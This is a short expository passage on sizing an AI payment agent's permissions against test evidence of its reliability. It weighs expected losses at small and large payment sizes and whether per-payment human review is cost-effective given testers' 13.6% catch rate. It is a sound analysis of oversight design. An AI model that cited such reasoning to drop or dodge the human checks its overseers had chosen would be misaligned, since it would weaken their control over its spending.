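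Under any scheme, larger permissions require stronger evidence of reliability. Suppose an agent makes 3,000 test payments without a serious error, which gives 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.1%. If it may spend up to 20 dollars at a time, and an error loses the whole payment, the average loss is below 2 cents per payment, so asking the user each time would be a waste. For invoices of 5,000 dollars, the average loss could be as high as 5 dollars. If the error rate is in fact 0.1%, a check that costs a dollar of someone's time is worthwhile only if it catches more than a fifth of the errors, and the testers caught only 13.6%.
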